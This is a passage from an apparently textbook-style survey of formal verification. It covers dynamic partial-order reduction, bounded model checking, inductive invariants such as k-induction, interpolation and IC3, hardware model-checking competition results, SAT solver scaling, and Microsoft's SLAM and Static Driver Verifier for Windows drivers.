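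DPOR's guarantee holds only if every run ends and the only choice is which process moves next, so a test has to fix the inputs. A single robot that passes n forks has 2ⁿ routes, and reordering actions would not reduce that number.

### One run for each class

The original DPOR can still start runs that are equivalent to earlier ones. A supplementary technique, *sleep sets*, stops these runs, but only after they have partly executed. *Optimal Dynamic Partial Order Reduction* (Abdulla, Aronis and colleagues, 2014) presented the first DPOR algorithm that provably explores exactly one run per class and never starts a redundant one.

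In an example from Abdulla and colleagues, p writes x, q reads y and then x, and r reads z and then x. The five steps have 30 orders but only four classes, because all that matters is whether each read of x comes before or after the write. If the first run begins with p, an algorithm based on persistent sets has to try each of the three processes first and starts at least five runs. Abdulla and colleagues proved that a smaller *source set* is enough. Here it contains only p and q, since any run that begins with r's read of z is equivalent to one that begins with q's read of y.

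Source sets alone do not prevent every redundant run. Reversing a conflict may require several particular steps first, and an algorithm that stores only the first of them can then choose a later step that leads to a redundant run. The optimal algorithm stores the whole sequence in a *wakeup tree*. On programs with few or no redundant runs to avoid, it took at most 10 per cent more time than using source sets alone.

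### Factorially many classes

Even an optimal algorithm has to explore every class. If n threads each write once to the same variable, the writes can happen in n! orders, each a separate class. *Quantifying the Advantage of Coarser DPOR* (Zhang, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether merging more runs helps. *Reads-from equivalence* ignores the order of writes as long as every read gets its value from the same write, so if no thread reads the variable, all n! orders form one class.

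Two tools, GenMC and Nidhugg, were compared on concurrent programs with bounded runs. GenMC explores one run per Mazurkiewicz class, and Nidhugg, in the mode used for the comparison, explores one per reads-from class. The classes on the right of the table are those that remain after merging.

| Program | GenMC | Nidhugg | Classes left after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock from the C library musl | 149 s | 249 s | all |
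| Treiber stack, static version | 353 s | 2,750 s | all |
| MCS lock | 3,080 s | out of memory after 9,297 s | all |
| Michael-Scott queue | 6,350 s | unfinished after 10,800 s | all |
| Sieve of Eratosthenes, 14 | 436 s | 27 s | 0.8% |
| 11 writers, no readers | 1,573 s | 0.01 s | 1 of 39,916,800 |

Merging removed none of the classes for the locks, the stack and the queue, which are widely used designs. A thread that joins a queue has to read what the previous thread wrote, so the reads determine the order. Nidhugg was slower on these designs because each reads-from class takes more work.

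Zhang and colleagues chose sizes that they expected at least one tool to finish within three hours, so the times do not show how large a program either tool can handle in general. Running time can rise sharply from one size to the next, though. One size of the Lamport benchmark has only 16 executions, GenMC took about a second on the next, and neither tool finished the one after that within three hours. *GPUMC* (2025) applies an optimal version of DPOR to programs for graphics processors and reports that it scales to several larger applications and detects errors in them.

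Engineers would like to know the number of classes before starting such a run. *State Space Estimation for DPOR-Based Model Checkers* (Balasubramanian, Khoshechin Jorshari and colleagues, 2025) proves that counting them exactly is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a Boolean formula. Under a standard assumption, no fast algorithm can even guarantee an estimate within a subexponential factor. The paper's practical method follows random paths through the search, multiplies the numbers of choices along each path, and averages the products. This average approaches the true number as more paths are sampled. In tests on programs with 100,000 to a million classes, a few hundred paths usually gave an estimate within 20 per cent, although the spread of the estimates is exponential in the worst case.

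### Where reduction fails

Partial-order reduction does not reduce the number of states to search when all components move at once, as in hardware with a common clock, because there are no separate steps to reorder. It also doesn't help with the two-bit counter built from automata, because at most one step is possible at any point in the search.

Calculating the best reduction is also hard. According to *Stubborn Transaction Reduction (with Proofs)* (2018), finding the smallest stubborn set in a state is NP-complete. Checking condition C1 exactly is harder still. Suppose an action b conflicts with A's next step and becomes possible only if the other components reach a certain target state. A's step is then a persistent set by itself only if the other components cannot reach the target before A takes that step. Deciding whether they can is a reachability problem, which is PSPACE-complete for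 products of components. Practical tools therefore use quick tests that sometimes treat harmless actions as dependent, which makes the reduction less effective but never causes the tools to miss an error.

### Several agents in one warehouse

For agents such as robots in a shared environment, the number of agents matters less than how often they compete for the same thing. Suppose 100 robots use 50 doorways, two robots at each, and only one robot fits in a doorway at a time. Each robot enters and leaves once. Each pair has 8 possible states, so the system has 8⁵⁰ global states, or about 10⁴⁵. A reduced search that keeps a table of visited states handles one doorway after another and visits 351 states. A stateless search has to cover both possible orders at each doorway in every combination, which gives 2⁵⁰ classes of equivalent executions, or about 10¹⁵, even though no doorway affects any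 other.

The table helps only because the two orders end in the same state. If the warehouse kept a record of who went first at each doorway, the reduced search would also reach 2⁵⁰ final states. An engineer could then check each doorway separately, if the property concerns one doorway at a time.

A bottleneck shared by many agents is harder for a stateless search than for one that keeps a table of visited states. Ten robots can go through a single doorway in 10! = 3,628,800 orders, and a stateless search may have to explore each of them. A search with a table visits at most 6,144 states, unless the state records the order.

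Whether moves are independent depends as much on what the agents observe as on what they change. If each robot checks every other robot's position before moving, it reads data that all the others change, so almost every pair of moves becomes dependent. If each robot looks only at its own aisle and reserves a doorway before entering, most moves remain independent. Partial-order reduction gives no benefit in a model where all agents move simultaneously in each time step, even if the agents never meet.

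Dynamic reduction suits agents whose use of shared resources is hard to predict from their code, because it relies only on what they did in each run. Flanagan and Godefroid compare it to "least-commitment" planning, in which a planner leaves the order of actions open until they conflict. Both methods save the most work when conflicts are rare. A fleet of robots is therefore easier to check if each robot has its own aisle, while a shared charger, lift or packing table adds orderings of actions that the search must cover.

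## A counter with a bug far from the start: bounded model checking and inductive invariants

Partial-order reduction does not help with a counter. If the counter has a bug at its highest value, a search must follow the whole count to find it. *Bounded model checking* looks only for violations within a fixed number of steps, k, and uses a SAT solver, a program that decides whether some assignment makes a Boolean formula true, to search for them. The method works very well if the bug is near the start. If the bug is far away, or if there is none, engineers usually need an *inductive invariant*, a condition that is true at the start and that every step preserves.

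### One formula for all short runs

Biere, Cimatti and colleagues (1999), in *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs*, introduced the method. They give each moment of a run its own copy of the state variables: s₀ for the start, s₁ for the state after one step, and so on up to sₖ. For a safety property, the formula is

Start(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (Bad(s₀) ∨ … ∨ Bad(sₖ)),

where T(s, t) is true if the system can go from s to t in one step. Any assignment that makes the formula true is a counterexample. If no assignment does, the system has no violation within k steps.

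In the faulty door model, which lets the door close on the robot, a state takes three bits. The formulas for k = 0, 1 and 2 are unsatisfiable. For k = 3 the formula has 12 variables, and the solver returns the same three-step counterexample that breadth-first search found. Because the tool increases k one at a time, the first counterexample it finds is the shortest. The one-robot warehouse has 2.56 billion states, but each state takes 35 bits, so a search of 50 steps needs 51 × 35 = 1,785 state variables.

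For a liveness property, whose counterexamples end in a loop, the formula also requires the last state to lead back to an earlier one. Clarke, Kroening and colleagues (2004), in *Completeness and Complexity of Bounded Model Checking*, found that the number of variables can grow with the square of k if a tool expands an LTL formula operator by operator, but grows linearly if the tool first translates the formula into an automaton. For one formula with nested "until" operators and a bound of 45 steps, the first encoding needed 39,898 variables and the second 6,828.

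Biere and colleagues tested their method on circuits for which BDDs were known to work badly. On a 16-bit multiplier, an improved version of the BDD-based checker SMV verified the lowest eight output bits but exceeded a gigabyte of memory on the ninth. The SAT-based tool PROVE verified all 16 in about 18 minutes. Another circuit was meant to give 15 users exclusive access to a shared resource. In a faulty version, both of the SAT-based tools they tested found a counterexample within about a second, while the improved SMV took 24 minutes. For the correct version, they could show only that there was no counterexample of length 5 or 10, because they did not know how long a counterexample might need to be.

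Deciding whether a violation exists within k steps is NP-complete if the input gives k in unary, as a row of k marks. The problem is in NP because a violating run of at most k steps is then a short proof that a computer can check quickly. It is also as hard as satisfiability, because a Boolean formula becomes a model-checking problem with k = 0 if every assignment to its variables is a start state and the bad states are the assignments that make the formula true. If the input gives k in decimal instead, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete again, because 31 digits are enough to write 2¹⁰⁰, and that many steps are enough to reach any reachable state of a system with 100 state bits.

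### A violation 1.1 trillion steps away

Suppose a 40-bit counter starts at 0 and adds 1 at each step, and an error appears only at its maximum value, 2⁴⁰ − 1. The shortest counterexample has 1,099,511,627,775 steps. The formula for it has 40 variables for each of about 1.1 trillion states, or about 44 trillion variables in total. A single assignment to them takes about 5.5 terabytes.

For every smaller k, the solver correctly finds no violation. Each formula is logically easy, since the start value determines all later ones and the solver never has to guess. But a tool that checked a thousand values of k per second would still need about 35 years to reach the error.

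Other methods do much better on this system. Simulating the counter at a billion steps per second would reach the error in 18 minutes, although a 64-bit counter would take about 585 years to reach its maximum at that speed. BDDs with iterative squaring would need about 40 rounds. An engineer can also shrink the counter to four bits or start it near its maximum, but only if they already suspect an overflow.

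### How many steps are enough

A *completeness threshold* is a number of steps such that, if no violation occurs within that many steps, the property holds. For a correct system the smallest such number is 0, so finding the smallest threshold is at least as hard as model checking. In practice, researchers calculate a larger threshold from the shape of the state graph, ignoring which states are bad.

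The *diameter* of a system is the smallest number d such that any state that can reach another can do so in at most d steps. For a safety property, only distances from the start states matter, and the largest such distance is a completeness threshold. The *recurrence diameter* is the length of the longest path that never visits a state twice. It is at least as large as the diameter and can be much larger.

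| System | Largest distance from the start | Longest path from the start without repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired door model | 4 | 4 |
| Robot that can jump between any two of 100 positions | 1 | 99 |
| 40-bit counter | 2⁴⁰ − 1 | 2⁴⁰ − 1 |

A four-step search therefore proves that the repaired door model is safe, but the counter's threshold is exponential in the number of state bits.

A SAT solver can directly test whether the recurrence diameter is at most k by checking that no path of k + 1 steps visits k + 2 different states. Testing the ordinary diameter requires a harder kind of formula, in which *every* path of d + 1 steps must have *some* shorter path between the same two states. Clarke and Lerda point out that the thresholds people can calculate are often too large to be useful.

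When the threshold is exponential in the number of state bits, the formula can have exponentially many variables. Known SAT algorithms take exponential time in the number of variables, so the method can take doubly exponential time in the worst case. Other LTL model-checking algorithms need only singly exponential time. Clarke and colleagues attribute the difference to the method's lack of a table of visited states. If a system passes through n forks whose branches join again, explicit-state search visits each state at most twice, but a SAT solver may consider all 2ⁿ paths. They modified a SAT solver to store visited states, which reduced the worst case to singly exponential time, but it performed worse in practice. Armin Biere had tried a similar algorithm in 2001 and got the same result.

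These bounds matter less for finding bugs, because the formula only has to be as long as the shortest counterexample. Some systems also have small thresholds. Clarke and colleagues cite a study in which about a quarter of the hardware components had a diameter below 20. They add that counters are the main cause of exponentially long paths that never repeat a state in hardware.

### A counter that resets at 1,000

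Now suppose the 40-bit counter resets to 0 after it reaches 1,000, and the safety property is that its value stays below 2³⁹. The system is safe because the counter never exceeds 1,000. A bounded search of 1,000 steps covers all reachable states, but it proves safety only if the engineer already knows that 1,000 steps are enough.

An inductive invariant that proves safety is a condition I with these properties:

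1. Every start state satisfies I.
2. If a state satisfies I, so do all its successors.
3. No bad state satisfies I.

The first two properties imply that every reachable state satisfies I, and the third implies that none of these states is bad. A SAT solver can check all three properties with a single copy of the transition relation, however long the system's runs are.

The property "value below 2³⁹" is true in every reachable state, but it is not inductive, because 2³⁹ − 1 satisfies it and the next value, 2³⁹, does not. The counter can never reach 2³⁹ − 1 from 0, but checking a single step does not show this. The stronger condition "value at most 1,000" is inductive. It is true of 0, adding 1 to any value below 1,000 gives at most 1,000, and 1,000 is followed by 0. No other set of values works for this property, because every value from 1,001 to 2³⁹ − 1 eventually counts up to 2³⁹.

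Many systems allow more choice of invariant. In the full warehouse, with the repaired door rule, the condition "if the robot is in a doorway, that door is open" is already inductive. It does not mention the parcels, so nobody needs to work out which of their 3,200,000 arrangements are possible. An inductive invariant can therefore be far simpler than an exact description of the reachable states, which a BDD-based search has to calculate.

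### Searching for an invariant

The simplest extension of bounded model checking is *k-induction*, which Mary Sheeran, Satnam Singh and Gunnar Stålmarck published in 2000. It checks that the first k states of every run are good, and that any k consecutive good states can be followed only by a good one. For k = 1 this is ordinary induction.

Suppose the resetting counter must never have the value 1,003. With k = 1 the proof fails, because 1,002 is a good state that leads to 1,003. With k = 2 it fails because 1,001 and 1,002 are two good states in a row that lead to 1,003. With k = 3 it succeeds, because no value leads to 1,001, so no three good states in a row come before 1,003. For the original property, "value below 2³⁹", the unreachable values from 1,001 to 2³⁹ − 1 form a much longer chain, and k-induction succeeds only when k reaches about 550 billion. If the second check considers only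 paths without repeated states, the method eventually gives an answer for every finite system, but k may have to be enormous.

*Interpolation*, which Kenneth McMillan applied to model checking in 2003, gets invariants from the solver's proofs. If formulas A and B cannot both be true, an interpolant is a formula that follows from A, contradicts B and uses only variables that occur in both. A model checker splits the bounded formula after the first step. A contains the start condition and the first step, and B contains the remaining steps and the requirement that a bad state is reached. They share only the variables of s₁, so the interpolant describes a set of states. This set includes every state reachable in one step, and none of its members can reach a bad state in the remaining steps.

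The tool adds this set to the start states and repeats the calculation. If a round adds nothing new, the accumulated set is an inductive invariant. If the formula becomes satisfiable after the set has grown, the run it describes may start in a state the system cannot reach, so the tool goes back to the real start states and increases k.

For the resetting counter and a bound of ten steps, the strongest interpolant is "s₁ = 1". With interpolants this strong, the tool adds one value per round and needs about 1,000 rounds. The weakest is "s₁ is at most 2³⁹ − 10", which covers every value from which nine more steps cannot reach 2³⁹. With this interpolant, the next formula is satisfiable and the tool has to start again. The useful interpolant, "s₁ is at most 1,000", is between these two in strength. McMillan's construction takes time proportional to the length of the solver's proof, but the interpolant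 it produces depends on that proof.

*IC3*, which Aaron Bradley published in 2011, uses at most one copy of the transition relation at a time. It keeps a sequence of sets of states F₀, F₁, F₂ and so on. F₀ contains the start states, and each later Fᵢ contains every state reachable within i steps, usually along with many others.

IC3 looks for a state in the last set that can lead to a bad state in one step. If no state in the previous set leads to it, IC3 removes it, along with as many similar states as possible. If some state does, IC3 tries to remove that predecessor first. If the predecessors go back to a start state, their chain is a counterexample. When two neighbouring sets become equal, no step leaves that set, and it is an inductive invariant.

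IC3 removes states by adding *clauses*, statements of the form "this bit is 0 or that bit is 1 or …". For the resetting counter, it first has to remove 2³⁹ − 1, whose bits 0 to 38 are all 1. It may do this with the more general clause "bit 38 is 0". That clause keeps holding only if 2³⁸ − 1 is also excluded, because the counter goes from there to 2³⁸, whose bit 38 is 1. So IC3 needs "bit 37 is 0" as well, and so on down to bit 10. Four more clauses exclude the values 1,008 to 1,023, then 1,004 to 1,007, then 1,002 and 1,003, and finally 1,001, which has no predecessor. With the property itself, "bit 39 is 0", this makes 34 clauses, which together are equivalent to "the value is at most 1,000". If IC3 generalises less well, it can spend a long time removing values in small groups.

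### Safe systems without a short invariant

Every safe system has an inductive invariant, since its set of reachable states is one, but a short description of an invariant may not exist. Suppose that every safe product of components had an inductive invariant that a Boolean formula of polynomial size could describe. A system would then be safe if and only if

there is a formula I of polynomial size such that, for all states s and t, Start(s) → I(s), I(s) ∧ T(s, t) → I(t), and I(s) → ¬Bad(s).

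For a given I, s and t, a computer can check the three conditions in polynomial time. The statement therefore has the "some … every" form of problems in Σ₂ᵖ, which also appeared in the limits on BDDs. Since safety is PSPACE-complete, Σ₂ᵖ would contain all of PSPACE.

Σ₂ᵖ is at the second level of the *polynomial hierarchy*, a series of classes that begins with NP and coNP and allows one more alternation between "some" and "every" at each level. If PSPACE is not contained in Σ₂ᵖ, the same assumption used for the result on BDDs, then some safe systems have no inductive invariant of polynomial size, even when invariants can be written as circuits, BDDs or any other notation in which a computer can quickly check whether a state belongs to a set.

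The conjecture that NP differs from PSPACE is not quite enough for this conclusion. It rules out short certificates that a computer can check in polynomial time, but checking an inductive invariant is a coNP problem, because the second condition covers all pairs of states. This check can take longer than finding the invariant. Froleyks, Yu and Biere (2025) list a problem that the model checker rIC3 solved in about 14 minutes, while the older SAT solver MiniSat needed more than ten hours to check one part of the certificate.

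We can prove a limit for a particular notation without relying on any conjecture. Suppose a system has 40 bits, all 0 at the start, and every step flips two of them. The number of 1s is then always even, so the system can never reach the bad state in which only the first bit is 1. It could reach that state from any state with an odd number of 1s, so "the number of 1s is even" is the only inductive invariant that excludes the bad state. Suppose we write this invariant as a set of clauses. A clause that leaves out any bit would also exclude some states with an even number of 1s, so each clause has to mention all 40 bits and can exclude only one state. The invariant therefore needs 2³⁹ clauses, about 550 billion. A BDD for the same set of states has 81 nodes. IC3 in its basic form would fail on this system unless the design contained a parity signal that the clauses could use.

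### Competition results

The Hardware Model Checking Competition gives a rough idea of how often tools find such invariants. In 2024 and 2025, each tool had an hour per problem, 16 processor cores and 120 gigabytes of memory. In October 2024, rIC3, which is based mainly on IC3, solved 248 of 319 problems in the category for circuits described bit by bit (HWMCC, 2024). The next best tool solved 217.

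In two other categories, one with memory arrays and one without, tools work with whole numbers ("words") instead of single bits. The organisers' comparison tools for these categories include BtorMC, which HWMCC describes as a simple bounded model checker. The table compares BtorMC with each winner, using the 2024 results and the 2025 results that Preiner and colleagues reported.

| Category | Problems | Winner | Violations found by the winner | Violations found by BtorMC | Safety proofs by the winner | Safety proofs by BtorMC |
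|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words, 2024 | 319 | rIC3 | 72 | 48 | 177 | 56 |
| Words and arrays, 2024 | 321 | AVR | 102 | 96 | 98 | 25 |
| Words, 2025 | 330 | rIC3 | 97 | 70 | 170 | 48 |
| Words and arrays, 2025 | 310 | Pono | 55 | 53 | 110 | 13 |

Overall, BtorMC found 82 per cent as many violations as the winners but only 26 per cent as many proofs. It used only one of the 16 cores, which put it at a disadvantage for both, but it fell much further behind on proofs. Its proofs probably come from k-induction, which it also supports. The bounded method's strength in finding bugs fits industrial practice. Froleyks, Yu and colleagues (2025) explain that several earlier competitions had a separate category for how deep a tool could search, because companies commonly rely on bounded model checking that goes deep without being complete.

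In 2025, 86 of the 594 bit-level problems and 171 of the 640 word-level problems were not solved by any tool. These numbers do not show what share of real designs a tool can handle, because the problems came only from researchers' submissions, and the organisers removed easy ones and limited how many came from any one family. The organisers also ran the 2020 version of ABC Superprove, a former winner. It solved 255 of the 330 bit-level safety problems, compared with 274 for rIC3, so five years of development added relatively few solved problems in this selection.

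Since 2024, tools in the bit-level safety category have had to supply a certificate for every proof, which an independent program checks with a SAT solver. Checking all of rIC3's 248 answers in 2024 took about four hours, while running rIC3 on the full set of problems took about 81. Preiner and colleagues report that rIC3 still outperformed ABC, the previous leader, which produced no certificates. In the bit-level categories of 2025, the checks found that 9 of 992 certificates and 23 of 833 counterexamples were wrong.

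The 2025 results did not give a year for the next competition. *Proceedings of the 26th Conference on Formal Methods in Computer-Aided Design* (Dutertre and Könighofer, 2026) lists no competition report, though the conference hosted the previous two editions.

### Why SAT solvers do well on circuits

Satisfiability is NP-complete, yet SAT solvers often handle very large formulas from hardware. Most of these solvers use *conflict-driven clause learning* (CDCL). The solver picks a value for a variable and derives the other values that follow. If this leads to a contradiction, it finds the cause and adds a clause that rules out the same contradiction elsewhere in the search. For example, given the clauses "not a, or b" and "not a, or not b", setting a to true forces b to be both true and false. The solver then adds the clause "not a" and never sets a to true again.

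Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding CDCL Solvers via Scalability Studies and Proofdoors*, measured how solving time grows with the number of steps. For each of 766 model-checking problems from the competition's collection, they generated a formula for every number of steps from 1 to 100, giving 76,600 formulas. They ran the CDCL solver CaDiCaL, with several of its optimisations switched off, on each formula and fitted curves to the times.

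| Growth of solving time with the number of steps | Problems |
|---|---|
| Linear | 333 |
| Polynomial, but faster than linear | 268 |
| Exponential | 148 |
| No clear pattern | 17 |

Growth was exponential in about one in five of these problems. The labels describe growth up to 100 steps and may not hold for longer runs. The full version of CaDiCaL might also behave differently.

Several well-known explanations do not account for the difference. Zhang, Xia and colleagues found that the structure of industrial formulas, clusters of variables with few connections between them, was equally strong in problems with linear and exponential growth. The ratio of clauses to variables did not distinguish them either. Low treewidth, the nearly tree-like structure that also keeps some BDDs small, cannot be the explanation. Every bounded formula is a chain of copies of the same transition relation, so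 an algorithm that went through the chain copy by copy would take time linear in the number of steps on all 766 problems, though possibly with a huge constant factor. CDCL solvers, however, showed very different growth on these problems.

The problems did differ in the size of their *proofdoors*. A proofdoor divides an unsatisfiable formula into consecutive parts and gives an interpolant at each boundary, which summarises everything about the earlier parts that matters for the later ones. For the counter that resets at 1,000, "value at most 1,000" can serve as the interpolant at every step. A solver that derives it can move on without returning to earlier steps. In the problems with linear growth, the solver usually derived small proofdoors, one boundary after another. In those with exponential growth, the proofdoors in the sample grew exponentially, and the solver typically did not derive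 them in order.

*Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers* (Singh, 2026) provides a theoretical basis for this. A formula with small proofdoors has a short proof that it is unsatisfiable, and an idealised CDCL solver can find such a proof in polynomial time. One such formula is used to check that a floating-point addition circuit gives the same result for a + b as for b + a. Older theories would predict that this formula is difficult because of how its variables are connected.

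Unlike the idealised solver, which always makes the right guesses, a real solver relies on rules of thumb. When Zhang, Xia and colleagues scrambled formulas from the problems with linear growth, CaDiCaL chose a worse order for its guesses, the proofdoors became larger and solving slowed down. Engineers also cannot yet easily use small proofdoors to predict solving time, because finding one requires calculating interpolants for the formula.

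## Windows device drivers: abstraction and refinement

By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every C program whether it follows a given rule. Microsoft nevertheless built a tool that answers this question for most of the device drivers it has checked.

A device driver is a program that an operating system uses to control a piece of hardware, such as a printer or a network card. Hardware manufacturers write many of the drivers for Windows, and a driver that uses Windows incorrectly can crash the whole computer. The SLAM project began at Microsoft Research in early 2000, as Ball, Cook and colleagues (2004) recount in *SLAM and Static Driver Verifier*. Its goal was to check automatically that a C program uses an external library's interface correctly. Ball and Rajamani (2001), in *Automatically Validating Temporal Safety Properties of Interfaces*, applied SLAM to drivers for Windows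 NT. The user had to supply only the rule to be checked. Microsoft later combined SLAM with a collection of rules for drivers to create the Static Driver Verifier (SDV).

### Ten lines with a lock

A spinlock prevents two processors from using the same data at once. A processor that needs the lock checks it again and again until it is free. If a driver tries to acquire a spinlock that it already holds, it waits forever. Drivers therefore have to acquire and release a spinlock in strict alternation. The following function is modelled on an example that Ball, Levin and Rajamani (2011) give in *A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM*:

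```
 1  void send(int x) {
 2    init(lock);
 3    if (x > 0)
 4      acquire(lock);
 5    count = count + 1;
 6    copy(data, buffer);
 7    if (x > 0)
 8      release(lock);
 9    return;
10  }
```

The function follows the rule because it acquires and releases the lock if x is positive and does neither otherwise. But x and count alone, at 32 bits each, have 2⁶⁴ (about 1.8 × 10¹⁹) combinations of values, so searching through individual states is impractical even for these ten lines.

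SLAM turns the rule into a small monitor that records whether the driver holds the lock. It inserts a call to the monitor at each "acquire" and "release". Acquiring a lock that the driver already holds, or releasing one that it does not hold, leads to an error state. The function follows the rule if and only if it can never reach that state, so checking the rule becomes a reachability problem.

SLAM then replaces the function with a *Boolean program*, which has the same branches, loops and procedure calls but only true-or-false variables. Each variable stands for a *predicate*, a statement about the original data. SLAM starts with one predicate, H, which means that the driver holds the lock. The last column of the table shows the program after SLAM has added a second predicate, P, which means that x is greater than 0.

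| Line | C program | Boolean program with H | Boolean program with H and P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | init(lock) | H becomes false | H becomes false |
| 3 | if (x > 0) | take either branch | if P |
| 4 | acquire(lock) | error if H is true; otherwise H becomes true | error if H is true; otherwise H becomes true |
| 5 | count = count + 1 | do nothing | do nothing |
| 6 | copy(data, buffer) | do nothing | do nothing |
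| 7 | if (x > 0) | take either branch | if P |
| 8 | release(lock) | error if H is false; otherwise H becomes false | error if H is false; otherwise H becomes false |

A BDD-based model checker searches the program with H and finds a counterexample that skips line 4 and executes line 8, releasing a lock that the driver does not hold. SLAM then tests whether the C program can take this path. The path requires x > 0 to be false at line 3 and true at line 7, and nothing in between changes x. A theorem prover shows that no value of x meets both requirements, so the counterexample is *spurious*, meaning it exists only in the simplified program.

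The contradiction involves the predicate x > 0, so SLAM adds it as P. The new Boolean program starts with an arbitrary value of P. It executes both line 4 and line 8 if P is true and skips both if P is false. The model checker finds no path to the error, which proves that the C function is correct for every value of x.

If line 5 were "x = x + 1", the same path would require x to be at most 0 at line 3 and x + 1 to be greater than 0 at line 7. The value x = 0 meets both conditions, so SLAM would report a real violation. The theorem prover also helps translate assignments like this one. If x is positive before the assignment, it is still positive afterwards (ignoring overflow). Otherwise, it may or may not become positive, so the Boolean program lets P take either value.

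With recursive procedures, the stack of unfinished calls can grow without limit, even in a Boolean program. The model checker therefore records, for each procedure, which values of the variables on entry can lead to which values on exit. There are only finitely many such combinations, so the search always ends.

### Why proofs carry over but counterexamples may not

This loop is an instance of *counterexample-guided abstraction refinement* (CEGAR), which Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues (2003) set out for hardware in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Symbolic Model Checking*. They first presented it in 2000, while the SLAM group was independently developing its version for C. Both groups built on earlier work. Robert Kurshan had used counterexamples to refine hardware models in the early 1990s, but his method either kept a variable as it was or let it take any value. Susanne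 Graf and Hassen Saïdi introduced predicate abstraction in 1997.

An abstraction groups the states of a system into abstract states. Let h(s) be the abstract state that contains the state s. The abstract system has a step from A to B if *some* state in A has a step to *some* state in B. An abstract state is a start state if it contains a start state, and bad if it contains a bad state.

Suppose the original system has a run s₀, s₁, …, sₙ that ends in a bad state. The function h maps each step to a step of the abstract system, so h(s₀), h(s₁), …, h(sₙ) is an abstract run that ends in a bad abstract state. Therefore, if the abstract system has no such run, the original system is safe.

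A counterexample in the abstraction may not be possible in the original program, because an abstract run can enter an abstract state at one concrete state and leave it from another. In the Boolean program with H alone, the abstract state "line 7, lock not held" includes states with x = 5 and states with x = −5. Runs that skip line 4 arrive there with x at most 0, but only states with x greater than 0 lead to line 8. Adding P separates the states with x greater than 0 from the rest.

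Clarke and colleagues find the point at which an abstract counterexample stops matching any real run, and split the abstract state there. Usually the state can be split in many ways. The coarsest split that removes the counterexample gives the smallest new model, but they prove that finding it is NP-hard, so their tool uses a good split that it can calculate quickly. They tried the tool on a Fujitsu design with about 500 latches (one-bit memory elements) and 10,000 lines of code, which two versions of the BDD-based checker SMV had failed to verify. The new tool simplified 144 of the design's roughly 350 variables and found a subtle error after three refinements.

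The same argument works for any property that all runs must satisfy, including LTL formulas. It fails for statements that something is possible. For example, the robot may be able to get back to its charger in the abstract warehouse only by a route that does not exist in the real one.

### Refinement without end

In a finite system, every refinement splits at least one abstract state, so the loop must stop by the time each abstract state contains a single original state. A program with infinitely many states has no such limit. Ball, Levin and Rajamani guarantee that each refinement excludes the latest spurious counterexample, but the loop may keep finding new ones and never stop.

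For example, a driver might count the packets in a queue twice, in variables a and b that both start at 0. It adds any number of packets, increasing both variables by 1 each time. Then it removes packets until a = 0, decreasing both by 1 for each packet. If b is not 0 at the end, the driver releases a lock it does not hold. This never happens, because a and b are always equal.

A refinement procedure that uses one counterexample at a time may add the predicates a = 0 and b = 0, then a = 1 and b = 1 after a counterexample with one packet, then a = 2 and b = 2, and so on forever. The single predicate a = b would be enough, since it is an inductive invariant. But the driver never compares a with b, so this predicate does not appear in its code.

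SLAM thus gives up guaranteed termination. If someone stops the loop early, the latest counterexample may be a false alarm, just as a warning from a simpler analysis may be.

### Rules and a model of Windows

A driver cannot run by itself because it is a collection of procedures that Windows calls, and these in turn call procedures in Windows. To check a driver, SDV adds a main program that calls an arbitrary one of the driver's procedures, or an arbitrary sequence of them if the rule requires it. SDV also replaces each Windows procedure with a simplified version, called a *stub*. For example, the stub for a procedure that can succeed or fail can return either result. SDV's proofs depend on the accuracy of these stubs. SDV can miss an error if a stub leaves out something that Windows does, and it can report a false error if a stub allows something that Windows never does.

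The rules also took a lot of work. Early on, a senior manager said, "It takes a Ph.D. to develop API rules." (An API is the interface through which programs use a library.) The SDV team later wrote guidelines, and summer interns began to develop rules. Experts in formal verification wrote only 60 of the more than 210 rules in version 2.0, which Microsoft released with Windows 7 in 2009. The effort was worthwhile because each rule applies to thousands of drivers.

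Microsoft was designing a new, simpler driver interface, the Windows Driver Framework (WDF), while the team wrote the rules for it. If a rule was hard to express in SLAM's rule language, the designers tried to change the interface. For the older Windows Driver Model (WDM), the rules came long after the interface, so the interface could not be changed to suit them.

### What SDV found

All the results below come from Ball, Levin and Rajamani, who developed the tool. Microsoft supplies the sample drivers in the table to driver developers, who often copy code from them.

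| Drivers | SDV version | Real bugs |
|---|---|---|
| 30 samples for Windows Server 2003 | 1.3 | about one per driver |
| WDM samples for Windows Vista | 1.4 and 1.5 | about one per two drivers |
| WDF samples for Windows Server 2008 | 1.6 | one per three drivers |
| WDF samples for Windows 7 | 2.0 | about one new bug per driver |
| Microsoft's own drivers and samples during the development of Windows 7 | 2.0 | 270 in 140 drivers |

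The 30 samples for Windows Server 2003 had already been thoroughly tested. Microsoft also ran SDV after all its other tools, which makes the 270 bugs stronger evidence than the count alone would be. The team had no reliable data on drivers from other companies.

In WDM drivers, 90 per cent of the defects that SDV 2.0 reported were real, compared with 98 per cent in WDF drivers. SDV gave no result in 3.5 per cent of the checks on WDM drivers and 0.04 per cent of those on WDF drivers, for example because it ran out of time or memory. The better results for WDF fit with its simpler design and its designers' attention to verification.

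One test run checked 100 drivers against 80 rules, for a total of 8,000 checks. The drivers had 450,000 lines of code in total, and the largest had about 30,000. The team stopped any check that took more than 20 minutes. SDV found a violation or a proof in over 97 per cent of the checks. The whole run took about 30 hours on an eight-core machine, an average of 13.5 seconds per check.

### Why drivers suited the method

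The rules for drivers mostly concern the order in which a driver calls certain procedures. Ball, Levin and Rajamani call such rules *control-dominated*. The Boolean program keeps the order of calls, so SLAM needs only the few facts about data that determine which calls happen. In the ten-line example, one fact about x was enough, and the contents of the buffer did not matter.

With k predicates, a Boolean program has at most 2ᵏ combinations of values at each line. Ignoring the call stack, a driver of 30,000 lines with 11 predicates has at most about 61 million combinations of line and values. A BDD may represent them far more compactly. With 40 predicates, the limit is about 3 × 10¹⁶, so state-space explosion returns if a proof needs many predicates at once.

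Many properties of data structures need more than a few predicates. For example, "every packet in this list belongs to an open request" covers arbitrarily many packets, so a fixed set of facts about the program's named variables does not capture it. In practice, SLAM could not prove properties that depend on such invariants. It is also poorly suited to checking numerical results, such as whether a driver calculates a checksum correctly, because they depend on data that the Boolean program leaves out.

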